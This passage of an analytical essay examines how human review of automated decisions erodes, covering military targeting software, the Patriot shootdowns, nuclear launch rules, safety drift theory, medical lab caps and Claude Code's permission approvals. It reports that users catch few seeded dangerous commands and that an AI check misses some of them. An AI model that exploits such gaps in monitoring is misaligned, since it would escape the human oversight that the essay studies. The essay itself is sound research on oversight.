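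These officials must verify that the weapon's design allows for appropriate human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Before troops receive the weapon, the officials also check its operators' training and its tests under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures. A substantial change to the algorithms, the mission or the intended targets requires a new review.

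Four kinds of weapon do not need senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode.
- Supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, if they target equipment.
- Supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, also against equipment.
- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jamming.

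The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* (AGORA) now requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of each waiver within 30 days and give the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. These notices let the defense committees see when an exception is becoming routine, but the public may not be able to, because a notice can include a classified annex.

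A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo senior review. Either no program had met the conditions in the seven years since the rule began, or those that did had received waivers. When campaigners asked again in January 2023, the Pentagon would not comment on specific weapons. The most advanced programs were still experimental at the time, and the review does not apply to research, so the silence does not prove that anyone evaded the rule. But no public evidence shows how strictly the reviewers would judge a weapon.

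The 2023 revision clarified the procedure and widened the exemptions. It added the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles. Zachary Kallenborn, then a policy fellow at George Mason University, pointed out that almost any shot by a drone in enemy territory could count as defending the drone, and that an enemy tank is equipment but has people inside. The revision also extended the exemption for defending bases to networked weapons supervised from elsewhere. If the network fails, the supervisor may be unable to see or stop what the weapon does.

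US policy has never banned autonomous weapons. About 30 countries and 165 nongovernmental organizations want a ban, partly because they doubt that anyone could be held accountable. The US government argues that automated targeting could hit military objectives more accurately and harm fewer civilians. If tests supported this claim about error rates, it could justify lifting the requirement for a human decision for a particular weapon in a particular setting.

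### Software that recommends targets

The directive covers weapons, but most of the software that helps choose targets does not fire them. A program might combine satellite images, intercepted calls and old intelligence files into a ranked list of buildings to bomb. On the usual reading, the directive does not apply to such a program because it excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems".

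Counting the program as part of a weapon would change little. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes software that identifies potential targets, brings them to an operator's attention and ranks the selected ones, provided the operator keeps control over which to attack. Semi-autonomous weapons need no senior review, so the whole arrangement is exempt if an officer approves every entry on the list, however quickly the officer does so.

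*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat this chain of software as a weapon system in its own right. One practical objection is that armies use many databases and mapping tools to plan attacks, and three of the Pentagon's most senior officials cannot review them all. A narrower rule could require testing any software that nominates targets, to measure its error rate and how many errors officers catch at their normal working speed. The law of war already requires attackers to take feasible precautions to verify a target, but it does not specify how long a check should take or how to measure whether it works.

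### Patriot in 2003

Some of the weapons exempt from senior review have a record of fatal mistakes. One is Patriot, a US ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. Its software tracks and classifies objects in the sky, and can recommend a launch to the crew or, in automatic mode, fire by itself.

On March 23, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait and killed both crew members. The software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The jet's identification signal was not working, and the battery was still waiting for some of its communications equipment. According to the British board of inquiry, the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The board found that the software's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were too broad and that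 the crew's training had not focused on spotting false alarms. If the Patriot crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed.

On April 2, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. According to the defense analyst Paul Scharre in *Army of None* (2018), the system had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, and a commander ordered the launchers made ready. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once they were ready, without a separate order to shoot.

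The two shootdowns had different causes. A person decided to fire on the Tornado and failed to catch the machine's error. With the F/A-18, people had effectively given up the decision, perhaps without realizing it, when they combined automatic mode with launchers that were ready to fire. More time and better information might have saved the Tornado, but the F/A-18 needed a system that could not fire until a person approved it.

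Automation also worked as the Army intended. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, reported in 2005 that Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. The board judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. A ballistic missile can leave a crew very little time to respond, so there is a good case for letting software fire at one.

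But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, or more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. If the software had mistaken one flight in 1,000 for a missile, it would have raised about 41 false alarms against nine real threats. The board noted that operators had learned to trust the software under a largely automatic procedure, which suited heavy missile attacks better than airspace with many friendly aircraft. It called for more operator involvement and control. The better solution may be to let the system fire automatically at objects that fly like ballistic missiles and have a person decide whether to fire at anything that could be an aircraft.

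### Twenty seconds per target

Patriot crews had to act quickly because something seemed to be flying at them. In the war in Gaza, much of the reported time pressure came instead from the number of targets commanders wanted.

In April 2024, the Israeli outlets *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* published an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers described a system called Lavender that rated how likely each person in Gaza was to belong to an armed group. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. Officers then approved the targets. One claimed to have had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval", and recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the person was a man.

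According to the same sources, the army authorized wide use of the system after staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found about 90 percent of them correct. A sample of that size can estimate an error rate fairly well. If the sample's error rate of about 10 percent applied to all 37,000 people, about 3,700 were wrongly marked. Checking a target's sex would catch a woman marked by mistake but miss a male police officer, aid worker or relative of a militant, so it would have caught almost none of the most likely errors.

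If this account is accurate, the army measured the software's error rate on a sample and accepted that rate for decisions to kill, while keeping an approval step in which officers corrected few of the errors. The sample provided no evidence about the officers' review.

The Israeli army denied the central claims. It said it did not use AI to identify militants or predict who was one, and that the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that attacking it was lawful. The officers were anonymous, and nobody has published logs showing how long the reviews took. Such logs would settle much of the dispute, as they would in the case of Cigna's doctors.

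### A thousand targets in a day

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to analyze drone video. The Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, now combines many kinds of intelligence and helps staff find, rank and assign targets. In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University described how an Army corps used it in exercises. About 20 people could match the output of the targeting staff of more than 2,000 used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and the corps wanted to reach 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. Twenty people working at that pace would each have 72 seconds per decision.

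Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. That is one every 86 seconds, though many people work in parallel, and planners had probably prepared many of the targets before the war. Checking each of 1,000 targets for half an hour would take 500 hours, or about 42 people working one 12-hour shift each. That is a small number for a force of this size, so the pace alone does not show that reviews were hasty. Whether they were depends on how many qualified people the military assigned to them, which it has not disclosed.

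One strike hit a girls' school in the city of Minab and killed about 120 children. Some accounts of the cause have more evidence behind them than others.

| Question | Answer so far | Source |
|---|---|---|
| What did the Pentagon's investigation find? | The Pentagon had released no findings by November 26, 2026 | Newsweek |
| Why did US forces strike the school? | Outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI | Press reports citing US officials |
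| Was Palantir's software at fault? | Palantir says there is no evidence that it was | Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) |
| Did Anthropic's model Claude play a part? | Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time; Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike | The Next Web (2026) |

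NOTUS similarly reports that the school was listed as a military facility in data that was reportedly out of date. If so, the software could have worked as designed and still recommended the school. A reviewer who checked the recommendation against the same database would have found a match. To catch the error, the reviewer would have needed a source outside the system, such as a recent image or a local map.

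The explanations reported in the press would require different remedies. If the data was stale, the remedy would be a rule that someone must re-verify each target shortly before a strike, especially when planners prepared the list months or years earlier. If warnings were ignored, a person caught the error but lacked the authority or means to stop the attack. Over-reliance on AI would be a case of automation bias. Without the Pentagon's findings, outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

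Amodei's statement that a human makes the final decision addresses only who decides. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Directive 3000.09 would not have helped either, because it does not require senior review for a missile aimed at a target that an officer has approved.

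### Anthropic's two limits

The day before the war began, the US government broke with Anthropic over the company's limits on military use of Claude. Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose and set a deadline of February 27, 2026.

Amodei refused, arguing that today's AI models are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in either use but would not let a contractor dictate how it operates. When the deadline passed, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other military contractors. Anthropic sued in March, and a federal judge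 in California temporarily blocked the measures later that month. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under another law.

The two sides disagreed less about current practice than about who should set the limit. The Pentagon's strongest argument is accountability, since voters can remove a government but not a software supplier. Commanders also need to know that a tool will work in the middle of a battle. Anthropic could answer that the supplier knows its model's weaknesses best, and that "any lawful purpose" is a loose standard when US policy permits autonomous weapons and the executive branch can rewrite that policy alone. If the limit is written into a contract, the Pentagon needs the supplier's consent to change it.

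Neither of Anthropic's limits covered software that recommends targets to a person, so Claude's reported use in Maven was compatible with both. Officers would have reviewed targets in Iran the same way even if Anthropic had won completely.

The government has since reduced its dependence on any one supplier. In May, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks. In June, the president told agencies in a memorandum to ensure that no company can, without prior approval, "disable, degrade, or modify" an AI system that US forces depend on, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet*. A supplier can still refuse to sell, but it now has less power to enforce a limit after the sale.

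### The order to rewrite the directive

The same memorandum, signed on June 5, 2026, ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09. According to CSIS, the update was due within 90 days, by early September, with yearly reviews after that. The stated purpose was to keep up with rapid advances in AI. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth asking what the Pentagon was considering, and warned that taking people out of decisions to kill would make it easier to go to war. Michael Horowitz, who led the previous revision, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons, but he wanted Congress to put the human role into law.

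In late July, Just Security described the update as still pending. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, three months after the deadline, so the 2023 version remains the latest public one. The Pentagon could have issued a new version without publishing it, but Congress should still learn of the change. A 2023 law requires the secretary of defense to tell the defense committees about any change to the directive within 30 days and explain why.

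The Pentagon is building an organization to use far more of these weapons, the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on September 30. An internal memo sets a target of October 1, 2027 for its initial operations and gives its mission as rapidly building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. It is hard to have a human decide on each target when using large numbers of cheap drones, because operators and radio links become bottlenecks. Planners will therefore be under pressure to have humans judge the mission as a whole instead of each target, which the directive already allows.

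### The Senate's attempt at a definition

In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that tried to clarify what "appropriate levels of human judgment" means. The draft combined several proposals, including much of the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), written by Senator Mark Kelly, a former Navy combat pilot. An academic quoted by Small Wars Journal (2026) said the motive was accountability, because the United States could be exposed if an autonomous system killed civilians and no human had clearly made the decision.

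The committee mostly followed a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. A draft on Coons's website (U.S. Senate, 2026) sorts systems into two levels by how much their failure would endanger human life. It covers any "artificial intelligence capability" as well as autonomous weapons, with some exceptions, so it could apply to the targeting software that the directive leaves out.

Under the committee's draft, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes it, a system would have to:

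- allow human operators to supervise it;
- give them a way to intervene or end an attack;
- include fail-safes that permit manual control;
- supply enough data for them to monitor it;
- keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets;
- comply with the law of armed conflict, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy.

The draft would also turn the directive's review process into law, so the Pentagon could no longer drop it on its own. It would create a repository to record failures, unintended behavior and near misses. It would bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgment, but would still urge the military to "maximize uses" of AI.

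Most of these requirements concern the machine. Like Article 14 of the EU AI Act, they would give a person the means to step in but would not specify how long the person must look, what they must read or how many errors they should catch. NOTUS similarly criticizes the text for not spelling out what human judgment would look like. The records and the repository may be the most useful parts. With a log of why the software chose each target and what the officer did next, investigators could estimate after a campaign what share of the software's errors officers caught. Testing would depend on an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two thirds.

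The draft had not become law by mid-October. The committee sent it to the full Senate on June 15 as *Senate Bill 4784* (Bill Sponsor, 2026), but on July 23 senators withdrew a motion to take it up (BillTrack50, 2026). By October 15 the House had passed its own defense bill, while the Senate's version had only the committee's approval (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). Negotiators normally merge the two versions before Congress passes a defense act around the end of each year, and they could keep, weaken or remove the committee's language.

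### Nuclear launch

Governments have been willing to commit to human control over the use of nuclear weapons, a commitment they avoid for other weapons. The US nuclear strategy of 2022 promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to the president's decisions on nuclear use. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The US defense act for fiscal year 2025 made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires "positive human actions".

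The Senate committee's draft would go further and prohibit the use of AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had sought such a ban since 2023. The rule does not contain the qualifier "appropriate", and the published descriptions of it include no waiver for urgent need.

The decision to launch nuclear weapons is easier to reserve for humans than the decision to carry out a conventional strike. A launch is a single, recognizable act, whereas choosing targets in a war involves thousands of small steps. Reviewers don't face 1,000 proposed launches a day, so they have no backlog to rush through. Safeguards such as two-person control are a small burden when an error could kill millions of people. Each nuclear power also benefits when its rivals keep a person in charge, because a fault in their software is then less likely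 to cause an attack on it. Even so, the Lima statement included no means of verification, and neither country can inspect the other's launch systems.

Lack of time weakens human control over a nuclear launch. After a warning of incoming missiles, a president may have only minutes to decide and would depend heavily on sensors and software. The Senate draft reserves the launch decision for humans but leaves out a ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed in a separate bill.

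A false alarm in 1983 shows why human judgment matters in the steps before a launch decision. On September 26, Soviet satellites reported five American missiles in flight. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning center, told his superiors that it was a malfunction. He expected a real attack to begin with far more missiles, distrusted the satellite system because it was still new, and had no confirmation from ground radar. Sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered the alarm. Petrov had no authority to launch missiles, so a rule requiring human control only over the launch decision would not have protected his role. Someone above him would still have decided whether to launch, but based on a false report that nobody had questioned.

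## By what steps does a reserved decision slip away?

A rule can reserve a decision for humans long after they have stopped making it. Cigna's doctors and GMAC's foreclosure staff signed far more cases than they could have examined. When there are more cases than the available people can examine, the organization's response determines how much of the decision those people still make.

### The arithmetic of a growing queue

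Ten reviewers with six productive hours each have 3,600 minutes a day. If 600 cases arrive, they can spend 6 minutes on each. If 2,400 arrive, they can spend 1.5 minutes on each, or keep to 6 minutes and leave 1,800 cases (75 percent) unreviewed. The organization would need 30 more reviewers to give every case 6 minutes.

Suppose the machine gets 6 percent of the 2,400 cases wrong, or 144 cases. Assume reviewers catch 60 percent of the errors when they spend 6 minutes on each case, but only 20 percent when they spend 1.5 minutes.

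| Response to 2,400 cases | Cases reviewed | Errors caught, out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Hire 30 more reviewers | 2,400 | 86 |
| Cut each review to 1.5 minutes | 2,400 | 29 |
| Spend 6 minutes on a random 600 | 600 | 22 |
| Spend 6 minutes on the riskiest 600, if they contain half the errors | 600 | 43 |

On these figures, properly reviewing the riskiest quarter of cases catches more errors than skimming all of them if that quarter contains more than a third of the errors. But it leaves 1,800 decisions unsigned, which an auditor would notice and the law may forbid. Skimming gets every decision signed, so an organization worried about compliance has a reason to choose it even when it catches fewer errors.

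The change can also be too slow to notice. If a queue grows by 3 percent a month and total reviewing time stays the same, the first month takes only about 10 seconds from each 6-minute review. In about four years the queue quadruples and each review is down to about 1.5 minutes, without any manager having to decide that this is enough.

### Eight routes

Shorter reviews are one of several ways in which people can lose a decision they formally hold.

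| Route | How it works | Early sign | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less time per case | Volume or targets grow faster than staff | Review times fall although the cases are no easier | The 20 seconds per target that Israeli officers described in Gaza |
| Batch approval | One action signs many cases | Many decisions carry almost the same time stamp | Cigna's PxDx refusals, according to former staff |
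| Raised referral threshold | Managers set the cut-off so that the queue fits the staff | Referrals stay flat while total volume rises | U.S. Bank's limit on money-laundering alerts |
| Reclassification as low-risk | A label exempts cases from review | The low-risk share grows without new evidence about risk | Meta's product risk reviews, where product teams can decide whether to request a manual review |
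| Routine waivers | One exception becomes the argument for the next | Renewals cite earlier waivers instead of new tests | The urgent-need waiver in Directive 3000.09, which could become routine |
| Targets or pay that punish disagreement | An override costs the reviewer time, money or standing | Overrides fall soon after a new target or bonus begins | UnitedHealth's reported 1 percent target for rehabilitation stays |
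| Lost skill or information | Reviewers stop practicing the task, or see only what the machine saw | Unaided results worsen, or reviewers stop opening original records | Polish doctors who found fewer growths without AI, though other causes are possible |
| Decision moved upstream | An earlier score or list settles the outcome | The final decision almost always matches the score | SCHUFA's credit scores |

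With shorter reviews, batch approval and punitive targets, a person still signs off on every case. Raising the review threshold or relabeling cases instead removes some cases from the queue, which may give reviewers more time for the rest. The organization can then truthfully report careful reviews even as people see a shrinking share of the decisions. Even a reviewer with enough time may have nothing left to decide if a score has already determined the outcome.

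Blocking one route can push cases onto another. If a regulator required 6 minutes per case and the budget stayed the same, the ten reviewers could handle only 600 of the 2,400 cases. Managers would have a strong reason to remove the other 1,800 from review by raising the threshold or relabeling the cases.

### Alerts capped to fit the staff

U.S. Bank's case shows how a cap on monitoring can hide a shortage of reviewers. Banks use software to flag transactions that show signs of money laundering, and staff investigate these alerts and decide whether to report the transactions. FinCEN (2018), the US Treasury bureau that enforces the reporting rules, found that U.S. Bank had capped the number of transactions it monitored instead of basing its monitoring on risk, and had too few staff to handle the alerts. The bank, which had more than $340 billion in assets, had 30 investigators, according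 to the law firm King & Spalding.

The limit kept the queue manageable, but it meant software alone effectively cleared everything below the cut-off. From 2007 to April 2012, bank staff tested activity below the cut-off and found "a significant amount of suspicious activity", according to Steptoe's *FinCEN penalizes compliance officer for anti money laundering failures*. The OCC, the bank's supervisor, had repeatedly warned that limits based on staff size could lead to penalties. In 2018, the bank's parent company reached a $528 million agreement with federal prosecutors to defer prosecution.

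Managers chose the limit deliberately, but this was still erosion because their evidence about the cases nobody reviewed showed that the limit was unsafe.

### Rasmussen's drift toward the boundary

Jens Rasmussen, a safety researcher at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, offered a general explanation of why safeguards weaken under pressure. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he describes work as movement within a space with three boundaries: economic failure, unacceptable workload, and unsafe work.

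Rules never specify every detail of a job, so people constantly try small variations. Managers reward the cheaper ones, and workers tend to keep those that take less effort. Both pressures push work away from the boundaries of unacceptable cost and workload and toward the safety boundary. Rasmussen expects a "systematic migration" in that direction, and an accident if the work crosses the safety boundary and cannot return.

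Backup safeguards make the drift harder to notice. When several safeguards protect against the same accident, breaching one usually has no visible effect. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. People responsible for its design, cargo, passengers, schedule and crew had each tried to save money or effort, and none could easily see how their choices combined.

A clinician who reviews software's refusals is also one of several safeguards. When the clinician skims a file, the software was probably right anyway, and the patient might appeal if it was wrong. On Rasmussen's account, reviews will therefore get shorter as the workload grows, without anyone ordering it, and each part of the system will rely more on the others.

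The foreclosure affidavits fit this prediction fairly well, because employees at several companies adopted similar shortcuts under heavy workloads. PxDx fits less well. There was cost pressure, but a team designed the practice and lawyers approved it, so it did not emerge from many small adjustments by staff.

Rasmussen thought that wider safety margins would tend to disappear under pressure and that safety campaigns would work only while they continued. He considered it more promising to make the boundary visible and let people learn to work near it. But a visible boundary helps only if someone with authority has a reason to act on it. U.S. Bank's tests made the boundary visible, and the bank still kept its limit.

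Rasmussen drew heavily on accident investigations, which provide little information about organizations that faced similar pressure and kept their safeguards. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces the drift in a computer model, which shows that the theory is coherent but not how often such drift happens.

### Vaughan's normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied why NASA kept launching space shuttles with a known flaw. In January 1986, the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch because O-rings, the rubber seals in a booster joint, had failed. Hot gas had damaged the seals on earlier flights. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recalls that she expected to find managers had broken safety rules, but discovered that the supposed violations had followed NASA's procedures.

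At NASA, a waiver was a signed document that recorded an extra review and allowed an exception to a launch restriction, but the commission that investigated the accident took "waiving" a restriction to mean ignoring it.

Vaughan calls the underlying process the *normalization of deviance*. Engineers found unexpected damage to the joint and treated it as a possible danger. They analyzed it, concluded that the joint could tolerate it, and officially accepted the risk. When the next flight returned safely, that decision became a precedent. Engineers then judged new damage against what they had already accepted, so they accepted more and more of it.

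Tight budgets and schedules made such compromises seem normal. Senior reviewers also saw little of the underlying argument. Engineers at the lowest level spent a day debating thick packages of charts, while the final review covered two pages in ten minutes. Everyone knew about the damage, but the documents that reached the top left out the doubts and conflicting data.

A similar pattern preceded the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, after foam from the fuel tank struck its wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) counted 4,222 items on NASA's most critical list, where a failure could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew. NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of them (77 percent), and more than a third of those waivers had gone unreviewed for ten years. Managers had also given a large foam loss in October 2002 a lower official status than earlier losses.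 Routine waivers and reclassification weakened the same safety process.

Vaughan worked on the Columbia investigation and wrote a chapter of its report, so the report is not an independent test of her theory. NASA later removed outdated waivers, according to *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers*, so an organization can reverse the buildup.

Vaughan's theory predicts that the erosion of reserved decisions will often leave orderly paperwork, like the PxDx letters that Connecticut's examiners barely criticized. The foreclosure cases fit the theory less well, because employees plainly broke the rules when they swore to checks they had not made.

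The theory also has limits. Vaughan notes in *System Effects* that NASA always stopped flights to fix clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct, and normalized only problems whose danger was ambiguous. Normalization should therefore be a greater risk for medical refusals, where many errors never come to light, than for a weapon that shoots down a friendly aircraft. Testing this would require a history of individual exceptions like the one Vaughan reconstructed from more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents. Few insurers, platforms or armies have released comparable records.

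If an organization hires more reviewers, Rasmussen's account suggests that reviews shortened by workload should lengthen again. Vaughan's suggests that staff who have come to believe a short review is safe may keep the habit even when they have time for longer ones.

### How often people approve an AI agent's requests

AI agents, which carry out tasks by running commands and using other software, create a new kind of approval queue. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, originally asked its user for permission before each command or file change. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these requests. An earlier figure, from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, was 93 percent.

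A high approval rate could be appropriate, since most commands are harmless. To measure how often people catch the dangerous ones, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Some of that drop may be because people who click quickly reach more requests. The testers were also in a test environment and might have been more careful with their own files.

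Users are more critical when Claude Code asks them to approve a plan, rejecting 39 percent. Many rejections probably concern preferences rather than danger, so this figure doesn't measure how often users catch dangerous plans either. Still, it suggests that people engage more with a few substantial questions than with hundreds of small ones.

Many users have stopped approving minor actions one by one. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had created a rule that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users approved all actions automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions' experience did so in more than 40 percent.

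Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to monitoring the work. But the interruption rate does not measure how well users catch errors. Users most often interrupted to supply missing information or corrections, and they also interrupted when the agent was slow or stuck.

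Anthropic has since taken most of these approvals away from users by default. In March 2026, it introduced an optional *auto mode*, in which a separate AI check blocks dangerous actions and lets others proceed, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). On August 14, auto mode became the default for new sessions on several plans. The check blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands from the experiment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions again.

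This was a release, because Anthropic announced the change and published its evidence. Anthropic compared auto mode with the review people were actually doing, which was poor. It had earlier called auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action, and it still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison agrees that constant approval requests do not work, but he points to the 11 percent of dangerous commands that auto mode missed (Willison, 2026). Anthropic's experiment also leaves open whether people would do better with only a few well-chosen requests.

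### Did the machines simply get better?

An organization can also have a good reason to reduce review, since a more accurate machine needs fewer corrections and the reviewers can be moved to other work. Anthropic's internal data partly fit this explanation. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

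Other data suggest that better models were only part of the cause. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1 percent of uninterrupted runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, and the increase was smooth across model releases. Anthropic suggests that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements all contributed.

A falling override rate doesn't show whether the machine is making fewer errors or reviewers are catching a smaller share of them. Suppose reviewers used to correct 50 of 1,000 cases and now correct 10. The machine's errors might have fallen from 100 to 20, with reviewers still catching half, so that 10 get through. Or the machine might still make 100 errors, with reviewers now catching only a tenth, so that 90 get through.

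| Evidence | If the machine improved | If review eroded |
|---|---|---|
| When review shrank | After tests of a better version | After volume rose or staff numbers fell |
| Where it shrank most | Where the machine is most accurate | Where the queue is longest |
| Catch rate on seeded test cases | Steady | Falling |
| Independent recheck of cases nobody reviewed | Few errors | Many errors |
| When the machine gets worse | Review increases again | Review stays low |

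The recheck is the most informative because it directly measures what reviewers would have faced had the review taken place. Sweden's breast screening trial provided reassuring evidence about dropping the second reader, whereas U.S. Bank's tests found suspicious transactions. The catch rate is harder to interpret. People are worse at spotting rare errors, so it can fall because the machine has improved, even if nobody has cut the time for review.

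Both explanations can be true. If the machine's errors fall from 100 to 20 per 1,000 cases and the share that reviewers catch drops from 50 to 10 percent, the number of errors that get through falls from 50 to 18. People affected by the decisions are better off, even though the review has become much less effective. But if a later update raised the machine's errors back to 100 per 1,000 and reviewers still caught only 10 percent, they would miss 90.

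## Which review mechanisms have held?

A review mechanism has held if there is evidence that people kept making the reserved decision and catching errors as the number of cases grew. Many mechanisms fail this test for lack of evidence. If an organization never rechecks its reviewers' work, nobody can tell whether they are careful. One of the fullest records comes from US medical laboratories, which had more cases than their reviewers could handle long before software was involved.

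### The Pap smear cap

A Pap smear is a sample of cells from the cervix, which laboratory staff examine under a microscope for changes that could lead to cancer. Technicians called cytotechnologists do most of this work. They refer suspicious slides to a pathologist, a doctor who makes the diagnosis, and clear most of the others themselves. If they miss an abnormality, the patient receives a normal result and has no reason to question it.

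In November 1987, a Wall Street Journal headline described "cut-rate Pap mills" whose screeners had an "incentive to rush" (Paxton, 2010, *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*). Some laboratories paid technicians by the case or set quotas of more than 200 slides a day. A quota that high left less than two and a half minutes per slide in an eight-hour shift.

California already barred laboratories from asking a technician to read more than 75 slides a day. Technicians could still volunteer to read more, and many laboratories encouraged this by paying per slide, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pap Smears*. Medical experts told the newspaper that error rates could reach 20 percent. One woman's tests went to three laboratories before a fourth found an abnormality that required surgery. Virginia did not regulate these technicians, according to a legislative resolution reproduced by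 the Virginia Board of Health Professions.

Congress responded with the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988. The law and its regulations combine several safeguards:

- Nobody may screen more than 100 slides in 24 hours, counting all the laboratories they work for. The maximum falls in proportion for shifts shorter than eight hours.
- Each laboratory must set a personal limit for each technician based on measured performance, and reassess it every six months.
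- A senior colleague must rescreen at least 10 percent of the cases that technicians judged normal, including some from high-risk patients.
- When a patient has a new severe abnormality, the laboratory must re-examine her normal slides from the previous five years.
- Everyone who screens Pap smears must take a regular proficiency test.

The cap closes California's loophole because it applies to the person. At 100 slides in eight hours, a technician has an average of 4.8 minutes per slide.

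Rescreening directly corrects only some errors. If a technician clears 20,000 slides a year and 40 of them are abnormal, a random 10 percent sample would include about four of the 40. But the sample also lets the laboratory estimate how many abnormal slides the technician misses, which it could not learn from complaints.

### Did laboratories obey the cap, and did accuracy improve?

Robert Bredt, a pathologist who inspected laboratories, told Paxton that he had never seen one catch its own staff screening too many slides. He found the violations himself with a calculator, usually to the laboratory's surprise. Staff checked that nobody had exceeded 100 slides but often forgot to adjust the limit for the hours spent screening. The limit for four hours is 50 slides, so a technician who screens 60 in that time has exceeded it.

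Bredt also estimated that laboratories set 95 to 99 percent of technicians' personal limits at the legal maximum, so individual limits had become close to a formality. But a laboratory that exceeded the legal maximum had to rescreen every slide the technician had examined that day before it could pass inspection.

The evidence on accuracy is weaker. Ann Moriarty, who chaired the cytopathology committee of the College of American Pathologists, said screening had improved since 1988 and credited workload limits, retrospective reviews and closer attention to abnormal results. She also said regulators had chosen 100 as the limit without scientific backing. Studies had found that technicians missed more abnormalities as their workload rose, which supports having a cap but does not show what it should be.

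The cap applied nationwide, so there were no similar US laboratories without a cap to compare against. Other changes could also have affected accuracy. By 2010, laboratories prepared well over 90 percent of US Pap tests with newer liquid-based methods, and many women also had tests for HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancer.

*Effect of the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988* used a simulation to estimate that cutting the share of abnormalities missed from 15 to 5 percent would prevent 66 invasive cancers per 100,000 average-risk women screened, if access to testing stayed the same. Critics of the law argued that higher prices would reduce access by deterring vulnerable women from being screened. A workload cap protects the people whose cases reviewers examine, but it can leave others waiting or unable to pay.

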